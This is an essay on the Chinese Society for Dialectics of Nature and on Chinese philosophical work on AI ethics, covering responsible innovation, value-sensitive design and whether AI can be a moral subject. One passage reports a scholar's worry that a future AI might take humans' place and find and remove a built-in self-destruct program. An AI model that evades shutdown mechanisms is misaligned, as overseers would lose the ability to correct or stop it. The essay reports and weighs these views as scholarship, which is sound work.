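# The Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature and its work on the ethics of AI

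## What the Society is and how it works

The Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature (中国自然辩证法研究会, "the Society") is China's national society for the philosophy of science and technology. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the Party-led umbrella body for the country's national scientific societies. The Society works through specialised committees, an annual conference and a journal, and Chinese philosophers have presented much of their work on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) through these channels. In English it also goes by the name Chinese Society for Philosophy of Nature, Science and Technology, which describes its scholars' current work more closely than "dialectics of nature", a term taken from a nineteenth-century Marxist manuscript.

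### What "dialectics of nature" means

Friedrich Engels drafted *Dialectics of Nature* between 1873 and 1882 but never finished it. He wanted to show that nature, like history in Marx's account, develops through contradiction and interaction, and that the science of his day supported this view. In China the title became the name of an academic field. In *中国共产党开创自然辩证法事业的历程和成就*, a 2021 history of the field, Zhang Yunfei (张云飞) of Renmin University's School of Marxism calls it the only discipline in the world that grew out of a single Marxist book and took its name. Zhang divides the theory into a view of nature, a view of science and technology, a methodology for research, and an account of how science and society affect each other. Ethics has an obvious place in the last of these.

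Marxists have long disagreed about whether nature has a dialectic. György Lukács, the Hungarian philosopher, held that dialectics concerns the relation between subject and object, and that nature by itself contains no such relation. Zhang replies that Engels had already treated interaction as the ultimate cause of change, and that nature is full of interaction. This does not quite answer the objection, since two colliding bodies interact without either being a subject. Much of the Chinese field avoided the problem by studying "artificial nature", the part of the world that people have remade through work and technology, where subjects are plainly present.

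The field grew large because universities had to teach it. The Communist Party taught Engels's text in its wartime base at Yan'an, and in 1981 the state made an introduction to dialectics of nature a compulsory political course for master's students in science and engineering. The rules have loosened since 2010, and students now choose the course from a short list. To supply teachers, universities trained master's students in the field from 1978, undergraduates from 1981 and doctoral students from 1984. In 1987 the authorities renamed the degree subject "philosophy of science and technology" to make exchange with foreign scholars easier. The 2009 national classification of disciplines lists both names, one of them in brackets.

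Some still resent the change of name. Zhang complains that "fleeing" dialectics of nature has become a fashion, and wants the field to keep its old name and its Marxist task. Other scholars treat the label mainly as an umbrella term for philosophy, history and social studies of science. Zhang calls the Society's tradition the "big pocket", a phrase associated with an alliance of natural science, social science and philosophy. That tradition is broad enough to include AI ethics, whichever side is right about the name.

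### From a research group to a national society

Organised research began in June 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a dialectics of nature group in its Institute of Philosophy. Yu Guangyuan and others had suggested the group, and Yu became its head. Yu (1915–2013) had studied physics at Tsinghua University and translated Engels's manuscript from German, and he later advised Deng Xiaoping on economic reform. A periodical, 自然辩证法研究通讯, followed in October.

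The fullest recent account of what came next is by Liu Baojie (2026), in *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, a history of Chinese philosophy of technology. Liu, a professor at Qufu Normal University, counts 515 papers in the periodical up to 1966 and picks out two short ones from early 1957. In one, Qian Xuesen, the founder of engineering cybernetics, argued that engineers solve hard practical problems by association and guesswork, and that dialecticians ought to find out how these "unscientific" methods work. In the other, Chen Changshu urged philosophers to attend to method in technology as well as in basic science. (Neither Liu nor Zhang has a known office in the Society. Their histories come from the wider Chinese field.)

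Engineering became a proper part of the dialectics of nature in 1960, at the field's first national symposium, in Harbin. Guan Shixu, Hou Zhenbing, Li Ming and others from the Harbin Institute of Technology brought a paper on a machine tool that could be assembled like toy blocks, and analysed its design as a movement of internal contradictions. The newspaper *Guangming Daily* printed the paper that November. Mao Zedong took a strong interest in it, and the Party magazine *Red Flag* reprinted it. Mao also asked for a sequel, which *Red Flag* published in 1961. The symposium set a direction for the field, which was to expand from the philosophical problems of mathematics, physics and chemistry to the whole of science and technology, including engineering, agriculture and medicine. The Soviet discipline kept the narrower name "philosophical problems of natural science".

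The Society dates from after the Cultural Revolution, but the date of its formal founding is unconfirmed. According to Zhang, Deng Xiaoping personally approved its establishment on 2 January 1978, and at first it was a permanent unit of CAST with the rank of a government bureau. In August 1979 it ran a national course in Tianjin on the dialectics of engineering and technology. As the journal 自然辩证法通讯 reported, it and the Society convened scientists and research managers on 6 November 1980 to discuss who should judge scientific results and talent. Neither Zhang nor Liu dates a founding congress, at which members would adopt a charter and elect a council, so a preparatory body may have run the early courses and meetings.

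In November 1985, Chengdu University of Science and Technology hosted the first national symposium on the philosophy of technology, where the Society decided to form a preparatory group for the subject. The group became the Society's committee on the philosophy of technology, which took a new name at its 1988 meeting and has met every two years since. Liu treats the Chengdu symposium as the point when the philosophy of technology became a separate discipline in China.

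### Chen Changshu and the Northeastern school

Chen Changshu, the author of the 1957 note, did the most to define the content of the new discipline. In 1983 Chen defined the philosophy of technology as the study of the general laws of transforming nature and set out eight groups of questions for it, on subjects including the relation between science and technology, the difference between an advanced technology and a suitable one, and the social position of engineers. Ethics is not one of the eight headings. Chen did ask about the value of technology, and included military, medical and environmental effects under its social value, but was mainly concerned with how a poor country could choose, import and improve machines.

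Liu and others call the group that formed around Chen the Northeastern school, after three technical universities in China's north-east: Northeastern University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology. Northeastern University opened a doctoral programme in 1993, and in 1999 Chen published *Introduction to the Philosophy of Technology* (技术哲学引论), which Liu regards as the first systematic Chinese work on the subject. The school started from artificial nature and specialised in technological innovation. Chen Fan, another of its leaders, later developed a framework for responsible AI.

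Attention to ethics grew gradually, and the doctoral theses that Northeastern University published as books suggest when. In the first series, from 2001 to 2003, five of the ten volumes dealt with innovation. Later volumes include Zhao Yinghuan on the ethics of high technology (2005), Wang Jian on ethical constraints on modern technology (2007) and Tang Li on American engineering ethics (2007). Liu reads this as a national turn from building technology to criticising it, but one university's series is limited evidence for a national change. Liu chose it because it was the only systematic one. It does show that the most influential school was training people in the ethics of technology well before AI became the pressing concern.

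Liu lists eighteen topics that Chinese philosophers of technology have taken up since 2015 in response to AI and related technologies, including artificial moral agents, value alignment, responsible innovation, machines replacing workers, and data sovereignty. Liu also acknowledges that the field still produces too little basic theory and has little voice abroad.

### What belonging to CAST involves

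CAST describes itself differently in its charter and on its English site, and the charter is the better guide to understanding the Society. The charter, *中国科学技术协会章程* (2021), describes CAST as a people's organisation led by the Communist Party and a bridge between the Party, the government and scientists. *About Us*, the profile on the English site, presents it as China's largest non-governmental organisation of scientists and engineers, with 210 national member societies.

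CAST's *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则* (2019) sets out the general rules for national societies. Formally, a society runs its own affairs through a members' congress, which meets every four or five years, adopts the charter and elects a council and supervisors. The council elects the president. But CAST's secretariat must approve the congress before it meets, and CAST must agree to any change of president or vice-president before the society votes on it. Presidents and vice-presidents should normally be no older than seventy on taking office and may serve two terms in a row. The Party organisation in the council answers to CAST's Party committee for scientific societies.

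A member society must accept CAST's leadership, carry out its resolutions and take on the tasks it assigns. In return, it can get money for its activities, send delegates to CAST's national congress and criticise CAST's work. Each society also undergoes an annual inspection. Under CAST's *全国学会年检、换届工作提示* (2021), CAST makes the first check and the Ministry of Civil Affairs announces the result. A society that neglects its work faces an order to improve, then a warning, and finally loss of membership.

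It is difficult to judge from rules alone how far this affects what a philosopher may argue about AI. The general rules commit societies to the "correct political direction" and, in the same article, to letting a hundred schools of thought contend. They contain no procedure for vetting individual papers. CAST directly controls who leads a society and when its members may meet to choose its leaders.

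### The committees, and which of them deal with ethics

A specialised committee is a branch of the Society devoted to one field. The council can set one up if the field has recognised leaders and a body of experts, and the committee has a fixed address and a lawful, fairly stable source of money. The committee can organise conferences, exhibitions and training within the limits that the Society allows.

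Under CAST's trial rules for branches, a committee has no legal personality, so the Society is responsible for whatever it does. A committee may not write its own charter or open a basic bank account, and all money from its events must pass through the Society's accounts. It needs permission to work with any outside body, and it must put the Society's full name in front of its own. Its head should normally be no older than seventy and may serve at most two terms. The Society can replace a committee's leaders or close it if it breaks the rules. A committee's statement on AI ethics therefore does not come from an independent institute.

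The Society has a committee for science and technology ethics (科技伦理), the usual Chinese term for the ethics of research, engineering and new technologies. In *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析* (2026), a paper on the field's uncertain identity, Wang Shuo notes that the Society and the national association for science studies and science policy had already created such committees before the Chinese Ethics Society recently did so. Wang is a doctoral student at Tsinghua University who has co-written a study of university ethics courses for the Society's journal. The paper gives neither a founding year nor a leader for the Society's committee, and both remain unconfirmed.

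Wang attributes the overlap to the fact that philosophers of technology and ethicists used to have little contact and began to merge only as the subject became fashionable. By Wang's count, Chinese core journals published about one and a half times as many papers on science and technology ethics and its branches from 2019 to 2024 as in all the years before. The Society took up the subject early, but many other groups now work on it, and in 2024 eleven societies jointly held a national forum on it.

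Ethical questions also come up in committees with other names. The committee on the philosophy of technology is the oldest with a clear founding date (1985), but its present head is unconfirmed. The committee on the philosophy of engineering, whose founding date is unconfirmed, had Li Bocong as a vice-chair and Wang Dazhou as secretary-general in 2020, both from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Universities supply much of the labour for the committees. South China University of Technology's *The Committee Founding and a National Opening Ceremony of Seminar About Physics* (2015) reports that the university's College of Marxism organised a founding meeting for a committee on physics and philosophy in December 2015, and that Wu Tong, a vice-president of the Society, hosted the ceremony.

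### Two journals with similar names

The Society's journal is *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法研究), which first appeared in 1985, the year of the Chengdu meeting. It is easy to confuse with the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法通讯), which belongs to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to its *About the Journal*, the university's journal is a monthly that started in 1979 with Yu Guangyuan as its first chief editor.

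The two share many readers and writers, as well as Yu, a founding figure of the field, but a paper in the university's journal is not a publication of the Society. Liu's history and Wang's paper both appeared in the university's journal. Changes to the journal's subtitle reflect the widening of the field. In 1981 it listed the philosophy, history and "science of science" of the natural sciences, and in 1982 the editors replaced "science of science" with sociology.

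### The Society's meetings and AI

The Society held its 2020 annual conference in Beijing from 9 to 11 October to mark the 200th anniversary of Engels's birth. Tian and Lu (2020), in *自然辩证法中国化*, reported on the thirteenth parallel session, on engineering, medicine and dialectics. The committee on the philosophy of engineering and the Heilongjiang provincial society ran it jointly, and more than forty people attended, including engineers and medical scholars. He Minghong, then the Society's president, visited the session and recalled early research on metal smelting, where optimizing each unit does not optimize the whole plant.

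Two of the twenty talks that Tian and Lu describe were directly about AI. Chen Antian of Peking Union Medical College drew on medicine, ethics and law to ask who is responsible when AI assists a diagnosis. Wang Pufan of the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences used three features of natural language to explain the successes and limits of language-processing software. Other talks raised related questions about engineering. Xia Baohua of Southeast University treated engineering as a social experiment and asked what "right to trial and error" engineers have, while Zhang Xinqing, also of Peking Union Medical College, discussed informed consent and ethics review in medical engineering. AI was still a side topic, but speakers were already raising the questions about risk and responsibility that philosophers would later ask about it.

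Five years later, the Society's International Academic Exchange Committee was one of eight co-hosts of Fudan University's *Workshop on Philosophy and AI* (2025), held in Shanghai on 11 and 12 October 2025. The others were departments and centres at Peking University, Beijing Normal University and the University of Hong Kong. Several of the twelve talks were about whether a machine could have a mind or be conscious. Zhu Yue of Tongji University asked whether concern for the welfare of AI systems is compatible with AI safety, and Hua Shen of New York University Shanghai spoke on how people and language models influence each other's values. The programme drew on Wittgenstein, evolutionary biology and computer science, and none of the printed titles mentions Marx or Engels. These arguments should not be credited to the Society, since Fudan was the host and the five named organisers are listed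 under their universities. The co-hosting does show that the Society lends its name to AI philosophy quite different in style from its own tradition.

The tradition is more visible in the provinces. Provincial societies for dialectics of nature are separate bodies with their own presidents and secretariats, and CAST's rules bar a national society's branches from using a province's name. A provincial meeting is therefore evidence about the wider field, but only indirect evidence about the Society.

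The Shandong Society for Dialectics of Nature, for example, met in Rizhao on 31 October and 1 November 2026 to discuss what AI means for dialectics of nature. Jining Medical University's School of Marxism was the local organiser, and the Shandong society's president, Gao Qi, chaired the opening. Nearly ninety people attended, according to the provincial secretariat's own report, printed in the Qilu Evening News's (齐鲁晚报) *当科技遇见人文* (2026). Ma Bailian of Shandong University argued that a marriage-like bond with a robot makes no ethical sense, because the robot's emotions do not arise from within and the exchange runs one way. Li Zhangyin, also of Shandong University, used Heidegger to distinguish a text's content from the meaning it has for someone living through it, and argued that machines can only ever handle the content. Zhang Mingguo of Beijing University of Chemical Technology discussed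 using AI to teach the compulsory-course material during a trial reform that would replace "dialectics of nature" in the course title with "Marxism and contemporary science and technology".

The discussants at Rizhao were unusually blunt for such an event. They told speakers to stop substituting new terms for analysis, to narrow their topics, and to find survey data or other evidence for their claims. Wang similarly complains that Chinese ethics research as a whole repeats principles and seldom studies what people do with a technology.

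The Fujian provincial society met in Quanzhou from 27 to 29 November 2026, opening on the day that scholars in Shanghai founded the separate China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. Quanzhou Net's (泉州网) *聚焦智能时代的挑战与回应 全省自然辩证法专家在泉州对话* (2026) lists talks on whether AI has a mind, on the limits of explainable AI and on how recommendation algorithms shape young people's values. Wang Yang of Huaqiao University gave one of the two keynotes, on the ethical problems that arise when people cannot see how an AI system reaches its results. The society's president, Zhan Zhihua, asked members to welcome technical innovation while facing up to algorithmic risk and human alienation, a worry Marx had about machines.

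## Responsible innovation and building values into AI

Advice to welcome new technology while facing its risks leaves open when to act. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why this is difficult. A young technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Much of the Chinese philosophers' practical work on AI tries to avoid this "Collingridge dilemma".

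Chen, Wang and Chen (2019) apply the dilemma to AI in *Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in China Based on Responsible Innovation*. All three belonged to Northeastern University's research centre for the philosophy of science and technology, a base of the Northeastern school. Chen Fan and Chen Jia published a review of Chinese philosophy of technology in the Society's journal in 2009. Wang Jian has no known link to the Society.

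They argue that strict control now could stunt AI and deprive humanity of one of its best tools against poverty and disease. But if governments wait until AI matures, control may be too expensive to attempt. They propose making ethical judgements at every stage, from research and testing to promotion and use. Developers and the people affected should negotiate a "moral consensus" and carry it through all the stages.

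Repeated judgement can at best shorten the time between a harm and its discovery, because nobody knows at the research stage what the harm will be. It helps only if the technology is still easy to change by then, which is why Collingridge recommended reversible choices. Chen and colleagues say little about reversibility. *How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), from the wider Chinese field, comes closer to addressing it with a legal framework that combines clear duties, public participation and review with room for trial and error.

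Chen and colleagues see two routes for ethical governance. On the internal route, designers build moral considerations into the product. Following the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, Chen and colleagues describe designers imagining how a product will shape conduct in different settings, assessing it with the people it affects, and simulating its use, perhaps in virtual reality. On the external route, regulators judge a technology by its consequences. Image recognition, for example, makes it easier to pay or travel, but also helps fraudsters and identity thieves. Few designers could foresee every such misuse, so the internal route cannot replace the external one.

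### Governing technique by the Way

Chen and colleagues cite a Chinese precedent, 以道驭术, "governing technique by the Way", which they translate as "technology domination by morality". They find it in three ancient schools. Confucians favoured farming, waterworks and metallurgy, which served the people, but the *Book of Rites* prescribed death for makers of strange devices that unsettled the public. Daoists held that people should use technique in keeping with the Way (道), the order that runs through nature and human conduct. Mohists, who spoke for craftsmen, expected artisans to work hard and live plainly, and condemned rulers who taxed the people to build luxurious palaces.

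Chen and colleagues treat the tradition as empirical support for ethical governance, but it is better evidence of what the thinkers wanted than of how ancient technology developed. The Mohists, for example, complained about palaces because rulers were building them. Chen and colleagues also concede that moral rules could control technology in ancient China because the technology was weak, whereas AI keeps breaking through ethical limits and ethics can now only mediate and adapt.

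They therefore take their practical steps from responsible innovation, a framework from Europe and the United States for steering a technology during its development. They draw on René von Schomberg, who wants innovators and society to respond to each other throughout, so that products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. They also take four activities from Richard Owen: anticipation, reflection, deliberation and feedback.

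### The framework applied to hiring software

Suppose a company plans to use ten years of its own hiring decisions to train software that ranks job applicants. Anticipation means working out beforehand how this could go wrong. If managers mostly hired men, the software may learn to mark down applicants with career breaks, even if the developers delete gender from the data.

Reflection means that developers examine their own assumptions. If they rank applicants by their resemblance to past recruits, they assume that past managers chose well. They may decide to predict job performance instead, and then notice that they have no performance data for anyone the managers rejected.

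Deliberation involves applicants, recruiters and other staff. Applicants will probably want reasons for a rejection, while recruiters may fear that published criteria will encourage people to tailor their CVs to them. Feedback means changing the software in response to these discussions and to trials. Recruiters could reread a random sample of rejected applications. The company could also agree in advance to suspend the software if women's shortlisting rate falls below four-fifths of men's, a rule of thumb that US regulators have long used. If 200 of 1,000 men but only 120 of 1,000 women were shortlisted, the ratio would be 0.6 and the company would suspend the software. It can do so only if it still employs people who know how to hire without it, so even a well-run project still faces the Collingridge dilemma.

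The four activities do not settle who decides when applicants and the company disagree. Chen and colleagues think China's official AI governance principles of June 2019 established the framework for action. But the eight principles, which include fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, are mostly aims, and a company could endorse all of them without consulting any applicants.

### Does the tradition add anything?

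*The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply 以道驭术 to AI. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei both teach at Dalian University of Technology. Wang co-wrote a 2024 paper on ethics teaching for the Society's journal, while Zhang has no known link to the Society. Wang and Zhang start from the original meaning of 道, a road, and extend it to the best way of doing anything. A "small Way" concerns only the worker, the tool and the material, while a "great Way" also includes society, nature, morality and health.

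Wang and Zhang argue that existing codes mostly react to harms that have already appeared, and that attention to the great Way would reveal trouble sooner. They are suspicious of products that clearly benefit their makers while users notice no improvement and must keep handing over data and waiving claims. They are equally suspicious of suppliers that manipulate customers and then blame the uncertainty of the technology.

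In the hiring case, a supplier might require applicants to record a video, let the supplier reuse the footage and give up any right to complain, without offering them a faster or clearer decision in return. Wang and Zhang's signs would reveal the problem before anyone had proved discrimination. That is useful, but a consumer lawyer could apply them without any ancient philosophy, and a careful developer would probably find them through anticipation.

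The tradition has more to offer on whether to automate something at all. Wang and Zhang retell the story of Cook Ding, from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, whose skill at carving oxen is good for body and mind. They then imagine a smart knife that carves better. They object that it would be expensive, hard to repair and dependent on central slaughterhouses, and that it would take away work that did the cook good. The first three objections fail if the knife becomes cheap and portable, but the last still holds. Responsible innovation is mainly a procedure that people with very different ideas of a good life can follow, whereas Wang and Zhang hold that skilled work is part of a good life. On that view, the company should also ask what its recruiters lose when they stop reading applications.

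They are less convincing when they say that AI imitates only the slow reasoning of the brain's left half, and so can never replace intuition. Many AI researchers instead liken a neural network's pattern recognition to fast, intuitive thinking. In any case, carving can be good for the cook even if a machine does it better.

### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method for the internal route. Batya Friedman, an American information scientist, set out the idea behind it with the psychologist Peter Kahn in 1992 and developed it in a 1996 article. The method combines three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual part, designers identify the people a technology affects, including those who never use it, and clarify the values at stake. For hiring software, they must decide whether fairness means equal shortlisting rates or equal treatment of equally qualified people. In the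 empirical part, they study the people and the setting, for example through interviews or surveys. In the technical part, they examine how existing systems help or hinder those values, and redesign the systems.

Zhang Haopeng and Xia Baohua discussed the method in the Society's journal in 2021 and 2023. Three other researchers at Xia's university, Southeast University, based a survey on the theory. *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public* (Zhang, Zhou and Zheng, 2025) measured how alert the Chinese public is to the values at stake in AI. None of the three has a known link to the Society, and the study appeared in the university-run *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*. Wang Shuo finds this kind of empirical work scarce in Chinese ethics research.

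The survey ran online in 2023 and produced 1,052 valid responses, 50.7% of them from women. About half of the respondents used AI often or daily, and about a quarter rarely or never used it. Zhang and colleagues recruited respondents by several methods, including convenience sampling and snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. They say the sample represents the public, but a non-random online sample cannot guarantee that, even with a balanced gender split.

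Respondents rated nine values on what Zhang and colleagues call a five-point scale, although they describe its ends as 0 and 5. The values were transparency, algorithmic fairness, job security, clear responsibility, human agency, emotional balance (whether AI meets people's emotional needs), value choice (whether AI's aims match human morals), information security and ecological protection. Three further measures covered how widely people thought AI's values extended, how important they were and how long they would last.

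Zhang and colleagues treated "value sensitivity" as a hidden trait that nobody can measure directly. They estimated it with a "multiple indicators, multiple causes" (MIMIC) model, which consists of two kinds of equation:

*sensitivity = (weight 1 × rating 1) + … + (weight 9 × rating 9) + remainder*

*indicator = (loading × sensitivity) + error*

The first equation relates the trait to the nine ratings, each with its own weight. The remainder covers everything else that makes one person more sensitive than another. The second equation applies separately to breadth, importance and persistence, and the loading shows how strongly that indicator reflects the trait. The computer estimates all the weights and loadings together, finding the values that best reproduce the pattern in the answers. The model has an advantage over averaging the three indicators because it allows for error in each.

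Transparency had the largest standardised weight, followed by algorithmic fairness, job security, responsibility, human agency, emotional balance and value choice. Information security and ecological protection had no statistically significant weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public is not yet very worried about these two. They suggest that better data protection has reassured people, and that AI's ecological effects are still too slow to notice.

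Their figures do not show low concern, since the average ratings of all nine values lay between 3.48 and 3.79 and each value on its own correlated positively with sensitivity. A value's weight measures how much sensitivity rises with its rating when the other eight ratings stay the same. If nearly everyone cared a great deal about information security, its rating would do little to separate more sensitive people from less sensitive ones, and its weight could be close to zero. Similarly, transparency's first place by weight does not mean that people rated it highest.

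The model fits the data well by the usual standards. Its RMSEA, a common index of misfit, was 0.048, and Zhang and colleagues accept values below 0.08. But good fit cannot establish the direction of influence. People may rate every value higher because they are already alert to the ethics of AI, in which case the first equation reverses cause and effect.

Zhang and colleagues left personal traits out of the model and compared groups separately. Neither gender nor working in an AI-related job made a significant difference. People aged 17 or under and people aged 56 or over scored higher than those in between, and scores rose with education. Zhang and colleagues explain the older group's score partly by its strong concern for information security, which fits poorly with their claim that the public pays little attention to that subject.

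The survey gives designers a reason to take transparency seriously but little idea of what to build. A rejected applicant might want to know that software ranked the applications, which facts counted, or how to appeal. Each of these needs a different feature, and a general rating of "transparency" doesn't show which one to build. The technical part of the study is also thin. Zhang and colleagues credit OpenAI with making GPT-4 more transparent through documentation, though they admit that this was not enough. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, however, withheld the model's size and details of its training data.

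Public concern cannot determine what companies should build. Data centres use just as much electricity whether or not anyone worries about it, and hiring software may fail a small group of disabled applicants whose survey answers barely change the average. Zhang and colleagues warn against relaxing information security because of their result. They offer the ranking to ethics reviewers as a reference, which is reasonable. It may help identify where a developer owes the public an explanation, but reviewers still need other reasons to protect a value that few people mention.

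### When values change in use

Some philosophers of engineering close to the Society doubt that designers can build values in at all. Li Bocong, from its committee on the philosophy of engineering, argues that people create value through labour over the whole life of a project. Wang Qinge (2026), in *From Divergence to Convergence*, contrasts this view with value-sensitive design. Wang, a doctoral student at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, also published a paper in the Society's journal in 2026 on how values in engineering change and depend on relationships. Wang writes about engineering in general, but the argument also applies to AI.

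Wang reports the criticism that a focus on design makes designers into moral heroes and hides the influence of organisations and users. Wang also takes up a distinction by the Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes between the value an object could serve and the value it serves in practice. For example, the developers of hiring software may intend its ranking as advice, but if busy recruiters read only the top ten applications, the ranking determines who gets an interview, although nobody has changed the code. Preserving the intended value takes continued work, such as training recruiters and enforcing the rules for using the software.

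Wang wants researchers to follow values through a whole "engineering value ecosystem" of people, institutions and technologies. This is still a research programme, without a worked case. Liang Jun, Gao Jing and Liang Yiwen proposed something more modest in the Society's journal in 2025, a set of indicators for judging imperfect engineering. As Wang summarises this line of work, engineering never meets a perfect standard, and people test and improve its value by reflecting on results. This approach suits the Collingridge dilemma better than promising to get the values right at the start.

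Three other recent critics, none with a known link to the Society, reject value alignment, the aim of fitting AI to a fixed set of human values. In January 2025 Xia Yonghong, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed "value symbiosis" instead, based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. In May 2026 Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, warned that people can come to adopt the values of their machines. Hiring software could plausibly have this effect, as applicants rewrite their CVs to suit the ranking and recruiters come to see a good candidate as one who ranks highly. Sun and Wang Jue respond by treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance, but the effect they fear does not require AI to be a subject, since applicants would also adapt to a points table on paper.

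## Whether AI can be a moral subject, and who is responsible for it

When Sun and Wang Jue treat AI as a subject, they take a side in a dispute among Chinese philosophers that goes back to at least 2017. A moral subject, or moral agent, can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, even if it cannot answer for its actions, as with an infant. Whether a machine could be either one affects whom people can hold responsible when it causes harm.

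### The debate from 2017 to 2021

Hou Naizhen's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022) surveys Chinese work on AI ethics from July 2017, when the government published its national AI plan, to January 2021. It stops almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now a historical record. Hou does not say that any of the scholars below held office in the Society, and cites none of their papers from the Society's journal, so they represent the wider Chinese field.

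Several of them denied that existing AI was a moral subject. Duan Weiwen called it a "pseudo-subject" in 2017, because designers make it imitate a subject without giving it self-awareness or free will. Liu Yong'an argued in 2021 that a moral subject needs conscious experience, and that AI has neither a living body to produce experience nor a first-person view of itself. Outsiders can observe only AI's behaviour, but the same is true of other people, so Liu's case depends on the claim that experience requires a living body. Functionalists reject that claim because they define mental states by what those states do, not by what they are made of. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun later used functionalism to argue, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, that AI could in principle be conscious. Both work at Xiamen University and have no known link to the Society.

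Dai Yibin suggested in 2020 that AI could be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Borrowing from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, Dai called it a "quasi-other", which depends on us but can still make a claim on us. Dai applied the term only to machines that have language and either attend to people, as care robots do, or have a meaningful relationship with someone. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping similarly reported that participants in tests of Jiajia, a conversational robot, knew it was not human but did not feel that it was a mere thing either. These tests are evidence about how people respond to robots, but they do not settle whether a robot can be wronged.

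Other scholars considered future AI. Zhao Tingyang feared a system that could invent language and reflect on its own workings as a whole, because it would take humans' place in the world. Zhao proposed building in a self-destruct program, but a system with those abilities might find and remove it. Wang Tian'en doubted that people could instil human values in AI, since they do not agree on those values, and hoped that a future superintelligence might help. But people would have to trust it before they could safely take its advice. Peng Guoxiang drew on the old Chinese idea that all things form one body, and thought a conscious AI might become a friend.

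At least one of these scholars has since changed emphasis. In *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养*, Duan Weiwen and Yu Meng (2024) call generative AI a relatively independent creative subject, no longer just an auxiliary tool. Creativity is a weaker requirement than moral agency, though, since a system may write a good story without being able to answer for anything in it.

### Confucian rules for robots

The philosopher JeeLoo Liu set off a more distinctively Chinese dispute with a paper on "Confucian robotic ethics", which appeared in English in 2017 and in Chinese in 2018. JeeLoo Liu wanted rules for robots that would work better than the usual candidates. Isaac Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm people or to let harm happen, so a robot that must harm someone either way may freeze. A utilitarian car might sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people, and few would buy one. JeeLoo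 Liu took three rules from the *Analects* instead:

- **Loyalty (忠):** a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
- **Reciprocity (恕):** if it has other options, it must not do what people would least want.
- **Humanity (仁):** within the limits of the other two rules, it must help people who are trying to become better, and refuse to help with wrongdoing.

Philosophers often test such rules on a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under JeeLoo Liu's rules, a robot diverts the trolley only if the robot is the driver, because that is its job. It never pushes a person off a bridge to stop the trolley. A self-driving car following these rules protects its passengers, even if swerving into a tree would save a school bus. JeeLoo Liu argues that when action and inaction would both hurt people, we would rather have machines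 that do not act.

Wu Tongli objected in 2020 that this turns virtues into a list of instructions. Confucian loyalty and reciprocity require judgement about a particular community and situation, such as whether the pedestrian in front of the car is a child. Fang Xudong argued in the same year that a robot that puts its role first may be morally indifferent. In the *Mencius*, anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity, but a robot gardener following JeeLoo Liu's rules would have no clear duty to put down its shears to help.

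JeeLoo Liu could answer that designers may include rescue in every robot's role. That would save the child, but the designers would then be making the moral judgement, and a robot following the rule of loyalty would only carry it out. Responsibility would stay with whoever assigns the roles, which is probably an advantage. Wu instead said that an AI is already a moral subject if it can judge situations for itself and adjust its rules. This standard is too low, because navigation software adjusts its route to the traffic without understanding why a driver is in a hurry.

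### From influence to responsibility

In *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) try to avoid the question of whether machines have minds by basing the ethics of AI on its role as an intermediary between people and the world. Both work at Beijing Normal University's School of Journalism and Communication and have no known link to the Society. Their paper appeared in the university-run *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*.

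Luo and Li describe three stages of AI. Narrow AI is an "instrumental moral carrier" that follows its designers' script. General AI becomes a "cooperating moral subject" that reasons and shares responsibility with people. Superintelligent AI begins to look like a "quasi-subject" that adjusts its own methods and is no longer fully controlled by its original programming or human will.

Luo and Li's examples do not fit these stages. They cite GPT-4, the therapeutic robot Paro, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as examples of general AI, and the system that times traffic lights in Hangzhou as an example of the beginnings of superintelligence. Paro, AlphaFold and the traffic system are all specialised tools, and the traffic system only adjusts the lights to meet a goal the city set. Luo and Li concede that such systems remain essentially different from real moral subjects.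 The three stages therefore give little support to their conclusion, which depends on the ideas they take from Peter-Paul Verbeek about how technology shapes conduct.

On this account, AI affects perception by making some things more prominent and others less so, and it affects action by encouraging some conduct and discouraging the rest. The hiring software does both by leaving a woman with a career break on page six, where the recruiter never has to consider whether the ranking treats her fairly, and by encouraging the recruiter to choose quickly from the top of the list. Luo and Li add that the two effects strengthen each other.

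Luo and Li's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. AI changes what people notice and do in moral matters.
2. Anything that does this takes part in moral practice, even without a mind.
3. An account of responsibility should cover everything that takes part, instead of looking for a single human culprit.
4. So responsibility belongs to a network of designers, users, technology and social institutions, throughout the life of a system.

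The argument is weakest where it moves from taking part to being responsible. A speed bump changes how people drive, and may save lives, but nobody praises it or holds it accountable. "Responsible" can mean that something caused an outcome, that it had a duty, or that it must answer for what happened. AI's influence shows only that it can be responsible in the first sense. To have duties and answer for them, a system would also need to understand reasons and be able to act on them, and influence alone doesn't show that it can.

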